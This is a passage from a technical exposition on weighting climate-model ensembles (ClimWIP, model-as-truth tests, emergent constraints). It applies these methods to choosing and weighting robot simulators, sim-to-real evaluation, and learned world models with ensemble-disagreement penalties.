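This last step does not seem to follow. An unsure developer gives some probability to both solvers being adequate and some to the first result being an artefact of its solver. A second solver would agree in the first case and probably disagree in the second, which is the contrast that Schupbach requires. Harris credits O'Loughlin with a more practical objection, that climate models differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which rival explanation a new model has eliminated. A robot developer can avoid this problem by changing only the simulator's solver.

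Harris also suggests that agreement can be evidence without any explanation of why the models agree. Suppose exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder, and an investigator doesn't know which person is the witness. The more people independently name the same suspect, the more likely the witness is among them. Similarly, the more simulators agree, the more likely it may be that at least one of them is adequate. This leads back to Parker's requirement for probable truth, and Harris acknowledges the same difficulty, that someone has to know how well the ensemble covers the possible models.

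### Common ground and remaining disputes

These philosophers all hold that the value of agreement depends on how many models agree, what the models share, and whether they would still have agreed if the claim were false.

One remaining dispute is whether agreement among models can be evidence about the world at all. The objection is that a simulator's output follows from its program and inputs, much as a theorem follows from axioms, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing by running it. Lehtinen reports in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised a version of this objection in 2025, and replies that real scientists don't know in advance what their models imply. When they replace one assumption and the result stays the same, they learn that it doesn't depend on that assumption and have more reason to attribute it to the parts of the model they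 kept.

But Lehtinen accepts that this alone is not empirical support. If the "no slip" result still holds with a different solver, the developer has learned something about the simulators. The result becomes evidence about the robot when combined with real measurements, such as the friction between the soles and the tiles. Lehtinen also stresses that agreement only raises a claim's probability, and may still leave it far from high.

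The other main dispute is over what to assume when nobody knows how the models' errors are related. Dethier would allow scientists to presume that agreement is evidence until someone finds a specific fault, while Parker holds that they first need a positive reason to treat it as evidence. A robot developer can often test this instead of presuming it, by recording how often the simulators were wrong when they agreed. But nobody can run that test for the climate of 2100, or for a floor unlike any the robot has crossed.

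## Weighting simulators by performance and independence

The simplest way to combine several simulators is to weight them equally, which climate scientists call model democracy. This works fairly well because errors in different directions partly cancel. Herger, Abramowitz and colleagues (2018) found in *Selecting a climate model subset to optimise key ensemble properties* that the plain average of 81 model runs generally matched observed temperature and rainfall better than any single run did.

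If every model gets equal weight, a model that several groups have copied is counted several times, and a poor model counts as much as a good one. Climate scientists knew about both problems for years but mostly kept equal weights because they had found no alternative that worked better in general.

### The hot model problem

The second fault was clear in CMIP6. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of its models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in CMIP5. But a review of past climates, modern observations and physical processes found a 66% probability that the sensitivity was between 2.6 and 4.1°C. The most sensitive models also reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those that scientists tested on the last ice age did poorly on that too. *Climate simulations*, a comment in Nature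 by Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), called this the "hot model" problem.

The IPCC therefore stopped using the plain average for its main estimates of global warming. It combined three studies that weighted the models by their agreement with observed warming, then added results from a much simpler climate model tuned to the narrower range of sensitivity. The resulting temperature estimates for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C below the plain average, depending on the emissions scenario.

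The hot models still help scientists study unlikely but very harmful outcomes, because the chance that the real sensitivity exceeds 5°C is small but above 5%. However, CMIP6 contained too many of them, which raised both the average and the top of the range.

The IPCC's correction covered only global temperature and sea level, so it was little help to someone studying rainfall in one region. Carbon Brief suggests a simple substitute: drop every model whose transient climate response (the warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled) lies outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C. The remaining models reproduce the IPCC's global estimates well, but the rule discards 40% of the ensemble, including models that may simulate well things unrelated to sensitivity, such as drought in the American south-west.

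### The ClimWIP weight

A weighting scheme can reduce a model's influence without removing it. The best-known one in climate science is ClimWIP, short for Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance, which Knutti et al. (2017) proposed. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, applied it to 33 CMIP6 models. The weight of model *i* is

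$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}$$

and the weights are then scaled to add up to one. *Dᵢ* is the distance between the model's output and observations, and *Sᵢⱼ* is the distance between the outputs of models *i* and *j*. The top of the fraction measures performance and shrinks as the model moves away from the observations. The bottom counts the model itself as 1 and adds a number between 0 and 1 for every other model, close to 1 for a near-copy and close to 0 for a very different model.

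Suppose simulators A, B and C are equally accurate, A and B are duplicates, and C is very different from both. The top of the fraction is the same for all three, so only the bottom matters:

| Simulator | Bottom of the fraction | Relative weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The duplicates together count as one simulator. If A and B were only similar, at a distance equal to σ_S, each would add 0.37 to the other's denominator instead of 1. A and B would then get weights of about 0.30 each, and C would get about 0.41.

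The two constants determine what counts as close. σ_D sets how quickly the performance term falls as a model's distance from the observations grows. The term is 0.37 for a model at distance σ_D and 0.018 for one twice as far away. A small σ_D therefore gives nearly all the weight to a few models, while a large one makes the weights almost equal, apart from the correction for similarity.

σ_S is less intuitive, because both extremes switch the correction off. If it is tiny, no two models count as similar and every denominator is 1. If it is huge, all models count as copies of one another and every denominator equals the number of models. In between, the scheme can separate clusters of related models from isolated ones. Brunner and colleagues set σ_S using models that had been run several times from different starting states. Such runs are copies apart from chance, so the distances between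 them show how close "close" has to be. This gave a value of 0.54.

As discussed earlier, output distance is an imperfect measure of independence because accurate models resemble one another. *Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance (ClimWIP)*, ESMValTool's guide to software that implements the scheme, warns of a different problem with using the independence term alone, which is that a model unlike all the others and unlike the observations would get a very high weight. A robot simulator with a serious bug could get a high weight for the same reason.

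### The model-as-truth test

Nobody can choose σ_D by checking which value best predicts the climate of 2100. Climate scientists use a model-as-truth test instead, also known as a perfect model test, in which one model plays the part of the real world:

1. Remove one model from the ensemble and treat its simulated past as the observations.
2. Weight the remaining models by how well they match that past.
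3. Check whether the removed model's simulated future falls within the range that the weighted ensemble predicts.
4. Repeat with each model in turn as the truth.

Brunner and colleagues used the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which should contain the truth 80% of the time. They chose the smallest σ_D, and so the strongest weighting, for which at least 80% of the removed models passed. A smaller value would have made the ranges too narrow. The chosen value varied from 0.35 to 0.58 depending on the period and the emissions scenario, and they used the average, 0.43.

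The test is too easy if the model treated as truth has a close relative in the ensemble, because the relative will receive a high weight and the weighted ensemble will predict that model's future almost perfectly. Abramowitz and colleagues recommend removing obvious duplicates first. Ideally, the models should resemble one another about as much as they resemble the real climate.

A more basic obstacle in robotics is the small number of simulators. The ESMValTool guide advises using more than 20 models. With five physics engines, the 80% rule would require four passes out of five, so one chance pass or failure could determine the constant. Adding variants of one engine with different friction wouldn't help, because they would be far from independent. But unlike climate scientists, a robot developer can tune σ_D on real trials, using some to calculate the weights and others to check the predictions.

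### Weighted projections from CMIP6

Brunner and colleagues measured performance by comparing the models with observations for 1980–2014. The warming trend counted for half of the distance between a model and the observations, and the geographical patterns and year-to-year variability of temperature and air pressure counted for the other half. The trend is the best single predictor of a model's future warming, but also the noisiest. Runs of one model can differ in their trends about as much as different models do, so a weight based only on the trend would partly depend on chance. The team limited this effect by averaging all of each model's runs.

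They then tested the whole scheme by treating each of 27 CMIP5 models as the truth, leaving out CMIP6 models directly related to the one being predicted. Their score compares the full predicted distribution with the outcome. Weighting improved the median score by 12–22%, depending on the period and scenario, but made the prediction worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%. In the worst case, for high emissions at the end of the century, the scheme favoured models with less warming because of MIROC-ESM's simulated past, but MIROC-ESM went on to warm more than the unweighted average.

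With real observations, the weights lowered the estimated warming:

| Scenario, warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100 | Equal weights | ClimWIP weights | Change in width of the 66% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high emissions | 4.1°C | 3.7°C | 13% narrower |
| Low emissions | 1.2°C | 1.0°C | 24% narrower |

The scheme gave the best-performing model about four times an equal share of the weight and the worst three less than a twentieth of theirs. Every model with a transient response above 2.5°C received less than an equal share. The scheme did not use sensitivity directly, so this result supports the IPCC's decision, although both relied on the observed warming trend.

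Brunner and colleagues also tested the independence term by entering one run of an existing model as if it were a new model. When they did this with MIROC6, one of the most distinctive models, its weight fell by almost half and no other model's weight changed, as in the example of A, B and C. When they did it with MPI-ESM1-2-HR, which is related to many other models, its weight fell by only about 20%, and several other models lost weight too. Most of these models shared components with MPI-ESM1-2-HR, but one had no obvious connection to it.

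### Why the best models can form a poor ensemble

A developer might skip the formula and keep only the most accurate simulators. Herger and colleagues tested this using 81 runs from 38 CMIP5 models. For each ensemble size, they compared the runs with the smallest individual errors, runs picked at random, and the combination whose average had the smallest error. Finding that combination required specialised optimisation software, because there are about 2 × 10²³ ways to choose 40 runs from 81.

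Averaging the best individual runs was sometimes less accurate than averaging a random selection. This happened with several sets of observations and for both temperature and rainfall. In one temperature comparison, the average became less accurate as the ensemble grew from one run to four, because several of the top-ranked runs came from the same model and their errors didn't cancel.

Two simulators with independent errors can make a better ensemble than two copies of a more accurate simulator. Averaging two copies of a simulator with a typical error of 1 centimetre leaves the typical error at 1 centimetre, but averaging two simulators with independent typical errors of 1.2 centimetres reduces it to 1.2/√2, or about 0.85 centimetres.

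Removing duplicates doesn't always help. Herger and colleagues found that an average with one run per institute was very often less accurate than the average of all 81 runs. A likely explanation is that modelling groups copy good models more than bad ones, so the full collection already gives good models extra weight. The same tendency reduced the effect of the weights that Sanderson and colleagues designed for the United States' National Climate Assessment. Skill and uniqueness partly offset each other, and the weighting changed projected temperature and rainfall only moderately.

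The best combinations were small, with 6 to 10 runs for temperature and about 12 for rainfall. For temperature, averaging only the runs in these combinations gave errors 10–20% smaller than averaging all the runs.

### Weighting the combination

ClimWIP evaluates each model separately, then corrects for duplicates. Herger and colleagues' best combinations suggest evaluating the models' combined average instead. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, June 2026) calls these two approaches individual performance weighting and ensemble performance weighting, and expresses both in terms of probability.

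In ensemble performance weighting, the quantity to estimate is the whole list of weights, **w**. If *mᵢ* is the output of model *i* and *y* is the observations, then

$$P(\mathbf{w} \mid y) \propto P\Big(y \;\Big|\; \sum_i w_i m_i\Big)\, P(\mathbf{w})$$

A list of weights is probable if its weighted average would make the observations likely. The last term, the prior, describes which weights seem plausible before anyone looks at the observations. The result is a range of possible lists instead of a single one.

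Ensemble weighting handles duplicate models without a separate correction. Grusdt and colleagues built two artificial models with equal overall error, one perfect in the eastern hemisphere and wrong in the western, and the other the reverse. The best average gives each a weight of a half. They then added copies of the second model. With ten copies, individual weighting without an independence term gave every entry a weight of 1/11, so the second model's total rose to 91%. Ensemble weighting kept both models' totals at about a half.

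A copy adds nothing new to the average. If A and B are duplicates, weights of 0.5 and 0 produce the same prediction as 0.25 and 0.25, or 0 and 0.5. The observations therefore determine only the combined weight of A and B, and each gets half of it when averaged over all the probable lists of weights. If C's errors are as large as theirs but unrelated, the average weights are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.5 for C, the same as with ClimWIP.

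Ensemble weighting also makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is, because averages vary less than the things being averaged. The size of the effect depends on the prior. Grusdt and colleagues draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of positive numbers that add up to one. A setting called α controls whether the lists tend to be lopsided (small α) or nearly equal (large α). If the answers of *N* models have standard deviation *s*, the weighted averages have, before any observations come in, a standard deviation of

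$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N\alpha + 1}}$$

For 38 models and α = 1, which may seem a neutral choice, this is less than a sixth of the models' own spread. With α = 1/38 it rises to 71%, so the prior still removes over a quarter of the spread.

The same thing happened with real models. Grusdt and colleagues weighted 38 CMIP6 models by how well their average climate sensitivity matched the evidence from the earlier review, which lowered projected warming and narrowed its range considerably. But weights drawn from the α = 1/38 prior alone, without any evidence, already narrowed the range. Equal weights gave a range 1.26 to 1.56 times as wide as this prior did, depending on the year. With α = 1, nearly all the narrowing came from the prior. Grusdt and colleagues therefore recommend setting α to 1/*N* and ask researchers to publish the projection from the prior next to the final one, so that readers can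 see how much the evidence contributed.

### Possible uses in AI training

Weights could set the mix of simulators used in training, or make a disagreement count for less when a poor simulator causes it. Both uses are inferences from climate science rather than established practice.

The developer would use each simulator's weight as its share of the training episodes. In the example of A, B and C, the duplicates A and B would together supply half of the episodes and C the other half, whereas equal shares would give two-thirds to what is really one simulator. PolySim's theorem about mixtures relied on ideal weights that only someone who knew the real physics could calculate. Weights based on a few hundred real measurements are a rough substitute that a developer could obtain.

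Individual weights, corrected for duplicates, seem better than ensemble weights for training a policy on several simulators. Suppose a box really slides 10 centimetres, and two simulators predict 8 and 13. Ensemble weighting would favour weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 13 = 10. But the errors cancel only in the average, and a policy trained on that mixture would be trained on slides of 8 centimetres in some episodes and 13 in others.

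Very unequal weights also undermine the purpose of training in several simulators. If one simulator gets a twentieth of an equal share, the policy gets little training in it, and the developer loses protection if that simulator is right about something unusual. Following the climate scientists' advice about hot models, a developer can give an implausible simulator a small share of the training but still use it to test for rare, serious failures.

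Discounting measures agreement by the simulators' share of the weight instead of their number. The ten simulators that conflicted over the warehouse robot's longer stride split six in favour and four against. If the four are copies of one program, they should share one vote. The six then hold 6/7 of the weight, or 86%, which passes the IPCC's 80% threshold, so the simulators no longer count as conflicting. If the six are the copies instead, the other four hold 4/5 of the weight, and the weighted majority is against the longer stride.

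Performance weights can also change what a disagreement implies about the training simulator. When a rival disagrees with it and no evidence favours either, the training simulator has at most a one-half chance of being right. If real measurements strongly support it over the rival, that chance may be well above one half, and the disagreement is less worrying. But the measurements have to come from similar situations. A simulator that does badly on dry floors may be the only one that represents water, so discounting it on a wet floor could remove the only useful warning.

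The developer should apply the weights to the spread of the simulators' individual answers. The spread of their weighted averages is too narrow, for the reason Grusdt and colleagues give, and would make real disagreements look small.

### What weights cannot correct

Every such scheme assumes that a model that matched the past well will predict the future better. Knutti et al. point out that a model's performance is easy to measure, but nobody knows how to convert that into a measure of how good its projections are. A model may also match the past well because its errors cancel each other out, then do worse when conditions change and they stop cancelling. Reifen and Toumi (2009) tested the assumption on 17 models, using 20th-century temperatures for the world, Siberia and Europe. On average, the models that beat the full ensemble in one period didn't do so in the next.

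Herger and colleagues found something similar in model-as-truth tests. Combinations of models chosen for their accuracy on past temperatures also predicted future temperatures well, because a model that is too warm today usually stays too warm. But they were hardly better than an equal-weight average at predicting how much temperatures would change. This is like choosing simulators that correctly predict a robot's walking speed, then relying on them to predict how much a heavier load will slow it.

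The right measure of performance therefore depends on the task. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2023), in *What aspect of model performance is the most relevant to skillful future projection*, compared several measures for projecting summer temperatures in China, treating runs from three models as the truth. Weights based on the past warming trend of the whole region improved the projections most. Weights based on the past average climate didn't improve them, and trends at single grid points were too noisy to help much. Weighting by the regional trend barely changed the projected warming by mid-century but narrowed its 90% range by 18%.

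Weights that improve predictions for one task can worsen them for another. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, a summary by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, reports that choosing models for their performance on one variable worsened estimates of other variables and made the uncertainty range too narrow. Choosing models separately for several variables and merging the results avoided both problems. A robotics team would need different weights for walking and grasping, and should recalculate them when the robot or the floor changes.

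No set of positive weights can remove a bias that all the simulators share. If each answer is the truth *T* plus a shared bias *b* and an error *eᵢ* of its own, then, because the weights add up to one,

$$\sum_i w_i (T + b + e_i) = T + b + \sum_i w_i e_i$$

The weights can reduce the last term and may even make it offset part of *b*, but the average always stays between the lowest and highest answers. A model-as-truth test can't reveal the bias, for the same reason a held-out simulator test can't, so Abramowitz and colleagues consider passing it necessary but not sufficient.

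The box really slides 10 centimetres, and the three simulators predict 12, 13 and 14. If weights can't be negative, the best possible weighting puts everything on the first simulator. The weighted spread is then zero, but the prediction is still wrong by 2 centimetres.

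## Predicting reality from differences between simulators

Climate scientists have a method, called an emergent constraint, that can in principle correct a bias shared by every simulator. Across an ensemble of models, they look for a relation between a quantity they can observe now and one they can't, such as the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. They then use the relation and the real observation to predict the second quantity. The method needs the models to disagree, because there would be no relation to find if they all produced the same results.

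### Fitting a line across simulators

Suppose a developer needs to know how far a box of glassware will slide after a hard push, but doesn't want to break any glass. A gentle push is safe to try. Five simulators predict these distances in centimetres:

| Simulator | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push, *x* | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Hard push, *y* | 21 | 23 | 30 | 37 | 39 |

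The simulators disagree about how far the box slides after each push, but those with longer slides after a gentle push also have longer slides after a hard one. The least-squares line fitted to the five points is *ŷ* = *a* + *bx*, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2.5. If the real box slides 9 centimetres after a gentle push, the line predicts a slide of 22.5 centimetres after a hard one.

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, give the usual formulas for the uncertainty of such a prediction. With *M* simulators and a real measurement *x*₀,

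$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{i}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2, \qquad \sigma^2(x_0) = s^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{M} + \frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right]$$

The 1 in the brackets represents the scatter of individual simulators around the line. The other two terms represent uncertainty about the line's height and slope, and uncertainty about the slope matters more the further *x*₀ lies from the simulators' average. In the example, *s*² is 3.3 and the standard deviation of the prediction is 2.2 centimetres. Without the gentle push, the developer would have had only the simulators' average of 30 and their standard deviation of 8.1.

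An error in the real measurement adds roughly *b*² times its variance to the variance of the prediction, so a measurement error of 0.5 centimetres would raise the prediction's standard deviation from 2.2 to 2.5 centimetres. Five simulators are also too few for the normal distribution that Schlund and colleagues assume, so the 90% range should be 5.1 centimetres either side of the prediction instead of 3.6.

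If the real box slides only 6 centimetres after the gentle push, less than in any simulator, the line predicts 15 centimetres after the hard push, also less than in any simulator. No weighted average of the simulators' results with positive weights could produce that prediction. But the prediction is right only if the real box follows the same relation as the simulated ones. If the real distance after the hard push is 5 centimetres off the line, the prediction is wrong by 5 centimetres, and the formula can't reveal this error because it uses only the scatter among simulators.

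### The snow-albedo relation

The classic emergent constraint concerns snow. Melting snow exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and warms further. In *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, Hall and Qu (2006) measured the strength of this feedback in 17 climate models as the change in the land's albedo (the share of sunlight it reflects) per degree of warming. Under future climate change, the strength varied threefold between models.

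Northern snow also melts every spring. Hall and Qu therefore divided each model's change in albedo from April to May by its change in temperature over the same period. These seasonal values accounted for 92% of the variance in the climate-change values. The slope of the line was close to one, so a model's seasonal value was a good estimate of its climate-change value.

The physical explanation for the relation is that snow responds to warmth so quickly that its retreat during one spring closely resembles its retreat over a century of warming. Satellites had recorded nearly 20 springs, enough for a stable estimate of the real seasonal value. Three models came very close to that value, while the feedback was too weak in eleven and too strong in three.

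The satellite estimate is also uncertain, because the instruments measured reflected light in a single visible band and the data's producers converted this to the whole spectrum. But the models with the weakest feedback could be right only if the satellite data overstated the change in albedo from April to May by a factor of two, which Hall and Qu consider improbable.

The relation also held when tested on new models. According to *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, it is as strong in CMIP6 as in earlier generations, and a similar relation for sea ice is slightly weaker. Hall and Qu had hoped that modellers would use the observations to correct how their models simulate snow, which would bring the models' feedbacks closer together. But the feedbacks varied about as much in CMIP6 as in CMIP5, partly because a few models still simulate snow cover poorly.

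### Relations that arise by chance

Hall and Qu had a physical reason to examine spring snow. In *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining* (2014), Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues tested what happens without such a reason. They automatically compared the climate sensitivity of 28 CMIP5 models with 41,741 features of the models' present climate, such as the average or seasonal range of a variable in one band of latitude. More features had a correlation with sensitivity stronger than 0.7, in either direction, than random numbers would usually produce, so the search at first seemed to succeed.

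The apparent success came from related models. Suppose a developer enters each of five independent simulators twice. The copies only repeat existing points, so the correlation between any two quantities stays the same. But a standard test now treats the data as ten independent points, and gives a 2.4% probability of a correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction arising by chance. The correct probability, for five points, is 19%, so the duplicates make a weak result look significant.

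Caldwell and colleagues corrected for this by combining the 28 models into a smaller number of independent ones. They repeated the test for every reasonable number of independent models and never found more strong correlations than chance could explain. They conclude that such searches are useful for suggesting relations, which scientists must then test against physical explanations. If the explanation came first, an ordinary significance test is enough.

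Robot developers would face the same problem with far fewer simulators. With five independent simulators and 100 unrelated candidate measurements, about 19 of the measurements would reach a correlation of 0.7, positive or negative, by chance.

### Constraints that weakened in CMIP6

A new generation of models offers a fairer test, because nobody could have used it to find the relation. Schlund and colleagues retested 11 published constraints on climate sensitivity that all predated CMIP6. For ten of them, the observable quantity explained less of the variation in sensitivity among CMIP6 models than among CMIP5 models. The table shows four of the eleven:

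| Observable quantity | Variation explained in CMIP5 | Variation explained in CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year variability of global temperature | 31% | 1% |
| Error in rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | 33% | under 1% |
| Response of tropical low clouds' reflectivity to sea temperature | 38% | 12% |
| Seasonal response of low cloud cover to sea temperature | 5% | 62% |

When Schlund and colleagues fitted the relations to CMIP6 instead of CMIP5, the 66% range for sensitivity was 51% wider on average. One relation, based on errors in simulated humidity, changed direction. Five of the 11 passed a conventional significance test, compared with eight in CMIP5. Five is more than chance would produce, but the test is too lenient because it treats the models as independent.

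The exception in the last row shows how much the results depend on the choice of models. The relation explained 38% of the variation among the original study's CMIP5 models that Schlund and colleagues could obtain. Adding 11 more CMIP5 models reduced this to 5%, yet the relation worked better in CMIP6 than any of the other relations.

Chance probably explains some of the failures, but the models had also changed. In CMIP5, differences in sensitivity came mainly from low clouds over subtropical oceans, and most of the constraints relied on those clouds. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean contributed more. Schlund and colleagues therefore suggest treating such a relation as a constraint on the process it measures, not on sensitivity as a whole. The snow relation fits this advice because it predicts only the snow feedback.

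A plausible explanation is also weaker support than a tested mechanism. Schlund and colleagues recount that a 2018 study led by Caldwell tested whether the proposed mechanisms could explain 19 constraints on sensitivity, and found only four of the constraints credible. The others either failed the test or could not be checked with the study's method.

### Errors in the structure that all models share

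A relation can have a sound explanation, hold in every available model and still be wrong about reality. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, demonstrate this with two very simple climate models. One treats the ocean as a single layer:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \lambda T$$

where *T* is the warming, *F* the heating from greenhouse gases, *C* the ocean's heat capacity and *λ* the strength with which the planet sheds extra heat. The other adds a deep ocean that absorbs heat slowly. Sanderson and colleagues ran 50 versions of each with different parameter values. Carbon dioxide rose for 140 years and then stayed constant for another 140.

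In the one-layer model, warming soon settles near *F*/*λ* once the heating stops increasing. Versions with a small *λ* are warmer throughout, so warming after 70 years is a strong predictor of warming after 280. In the two-layer model, early warming is a much poorer predictor, because the deep ocean continues to warm long after the surface has responded. Scientists who had only one-layer models would find a tight relation between early and later warming because those models lack a deep ocean, and they would make a precise but wrong prediction for the real Earth, which has one.

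Sanderson and colleagues conclude that a strong emergent constraint can itself be a sign that the models are too alike. They also describe direct evidence from perturbed parameter ensembles, where varying one climate model's parameters readily produces such relations because the same few parameters control both quantities. The resulting predictions generally fail for other models. By inference, a tight relation across a thousand random settings of one physics engine would be weak evidence about a different engine or a real floor.

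The danger is greater when the two quantities are less alike. Relations between past and future values of the same trend are relatively safe, because an error in the models is likely to affect both periods alike. Relations between responses to different influences, such as the seasons and a century of greenhouse warming, depend more on the models' shared assumptions. The snow relation is of this second kind, so its physical explanation matters more.

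One response is to learn the relation from real data instead of from differences between models. *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful* proposes using machine learning to find relations in historical observations that still hold as the climate changes. Scientists could check these relations with a model-as-truth test, though it would miss any change in the real relation that no model represents.

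### Simulated and real success in robotics

The closest practice in robotics is to correlate results across policies rather than simulators. Developers run several policies in one simulator and on a real robot, then check whether those that do best in simulation also do best in reality. The indoor navigation study in which agents slid along walls used this approach.

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (*SimFoundry*, 2026) describe a system that builds a simulated copy of a real scene from a video. They used it to compare general-purpose robot policies on seven tasks, testing five policies on the four easier tasks and three of those five on the other three. Each policy had 25 trials on each task it attempted. The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.911 across the tasks.

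Ranawaka and colleagues also measured ranking errors. For each policy, they found the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranked wrongly against it, then averaged these differences over the policies. The average was only 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The average correlation was more than 0.59 lower with PolaRiS, a rival system. PolaRiS does better when developers first train the policies briefly on its simulated data, but this comparison did not include that training.

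A high correlation doesn't mean that the success rates themselves match. For the three hardest tasks, the team first fine-tuned the policies on real demonstrations, and their simulated success was far below their real success:

| Task | π0, real / simulated | π0.5, real / simulated | GR00T N1.6, real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 100% / 34% | 100% / 64% | 40% / 0% |
| Store a marker in a drawer | 48% / 4% | 60% / 20% | 32% / 0% |
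| Throw away trash | 20% / 0% | 48% / 4% | 0% / 0% |

Success on these tasks averaged 50% in reality and 14% in simulation. On the four easier tasks, which the policies attempted without fine-tuning, it averaged 49% in reality and 47% in simulation.

The policies in the table are in almost the right order, but there are only three of them, and three pairs of unrelated numbers have a correlation of at least 0.9 about one time in seven. Simulated scores of zero also corresponded to real scores from 0% to 40%, so no line could recover the real rate from a zero. Ranawaka and colleagues partly solved this by starting the simulated trials with some steps already complete, such as opening the drawer. This raised most of the simulated scores and increased the average correlation on the three tasks from 0.90 to 0.95.

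The ranking in simulation can be the reverse of the real one when the policies have different training. On the marker task, π0.5 trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 60% of simulated trials and 20% of real ones, while the version trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 20% of simulated trials and 60% of real ones. The same reversal occurred on the trash task. A developer using the simulator to choose between the two versions would have picked the worse one on both tasks. The high correlations came from comparing policies that had no training in this simulator, so they don't show that it is a fair test of policies that do.

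### A proposal for learned systems

An emergent constraint for a learned system would use several simulators and a single policy. This proposal is based on the climate methods and is not established practice in robotics. Suppose a developer wants to predict how often a robot will fall while carrying glassware down a wet ramp. An easy real measurement might be how far one foot slips during a slow step, with the robot in a safety harness. The developer would simulate both the slow step and the full descent in each simulator, fit a line relating fall rate to slip across the simulators, and use it to predict the real fall rate from the measured slip.

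Before looking at the results, the developer needs a reason to expect the relation between slip and fall rate. Here the reason could be that both depend on the grip between the sole and the wet surface. The developer can test this by varying the grip within each simulator. If the fall rate rises with slip along much the same line in every simulator, the relation doesn't depend on one engine's structure. If the lines differ, as they did for the one-layer and two-layer oceans, the developer would need to know which structure is closer to reality.

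This kind of prediction also needs several largely independent simulators. Four related engines may be equivalent to only about two independent ones, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. The SimFoundry reversal suggests that the policy also should not have been trained in the simulators used for the fit. Otherwise, the robot might fall unusually rarely there because the policy had learned those simulators' peculiarities.

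Finally, the relation should hold for simulators left out of the fit. To test this, the developer would fit the line to all but one simulator, predict the omitted simulator's fall rate from its slip, and repeat this for each simulator. In the glassware example, lines fitted to four simulators predict the fifth to within 2.9 centimetres, which is small compared with the spread of 8.1 centimetres.

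Passing would show that the relation carries over between simulators, but the real ramp might still differ from all of them. If no simulator models the film of water under the foot, the real robot may slip very little in a slow step and still fall at walking speed. A few supervised descents on the real ramp would test for this. If these are too dangerous, the developer could keep the robot in the harness, measure slip at several speeds, and check whether it grows with speed as the simulators predict.

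## Simulators that are themselves learned

Instead of writing a simulator's equations by hand, a developer can train a neural network on recordings of a robot and use the network as the simulator. Researchers call such a network a world model. It can learn effects that no engineer thought to include, such as a film of water under a foot, but only if those effects occur in the recordings.

### Predicting the next state

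In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) built a network of this kind for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Fifty times a second, the network takes the robot's last 32 sets of measurements, including its speed, tilt and joint angles, along with the commands sent to the joints, and predicts the next set of measurements. To simulate a longer movement, the program treats that prediction as a real set of measurements, adds the policy's next command and runs the network again.

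A small error can grow this way, because every prediction becomes part of the next input. Li and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict *N* = 8 steps in a row from its own output, minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha^k\big[L_o(o'_{t+k}, o_{t+k}) + L_c(c'_{t+k}, c_{t+k})\big]$$

Here *o′* and *o* are the predicted and recorded measurements, *c′* and *c* are the predicted and recorded contacts with the ground, *L*_o and *L*_c measure the errors, and α sets how much later steps count.

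The more common method, teacher forcing, always predicts one step ahead from the true recorded measurements. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt the system and compared the two methods on recordings held out from training. The networks trained by teacher forcing had errors 10% smaller than the other networks' after one step, but twice as large after 100 steps and five times as large after 368.

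Once trained, the network replaces a physics simulator. Thousands of imagined robots start from recorded states, the policy picks their commands, and the network predicts the next 100 steps, or two seconds. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the reward calculated from those predictions. Li and colleagues moved policies trained this way onto a physical ANYmal D and a Unitree G1. During training, their method also kept collecting new data outside the network, which helped correct the network's mistakes.

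### Subtracting the spread from the reward

If the developer has only a fixed set of recordings, nothing corrects those mistakes. Training then favours any behaviour that the network overrates. If the network wrongly predicts that a robot leaning far forward will run fast without falling, the policy will learn to lean far forward.

The standard defence is to train several networks on the recordings and reduce the reward wherever their predictions differ:

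$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

In this formula, *r* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, *u* measures the uncertainty, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives this as the generic form and notes that *u* usually comes from disagreement within an ensemble. Suppose a cautious step has a reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while a bold one has a reward of 1.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, the cautious step scores higher after the penalty (0.8 against 0.7), but with λ = 0.5 the bold one does (0.95 against 0.85).

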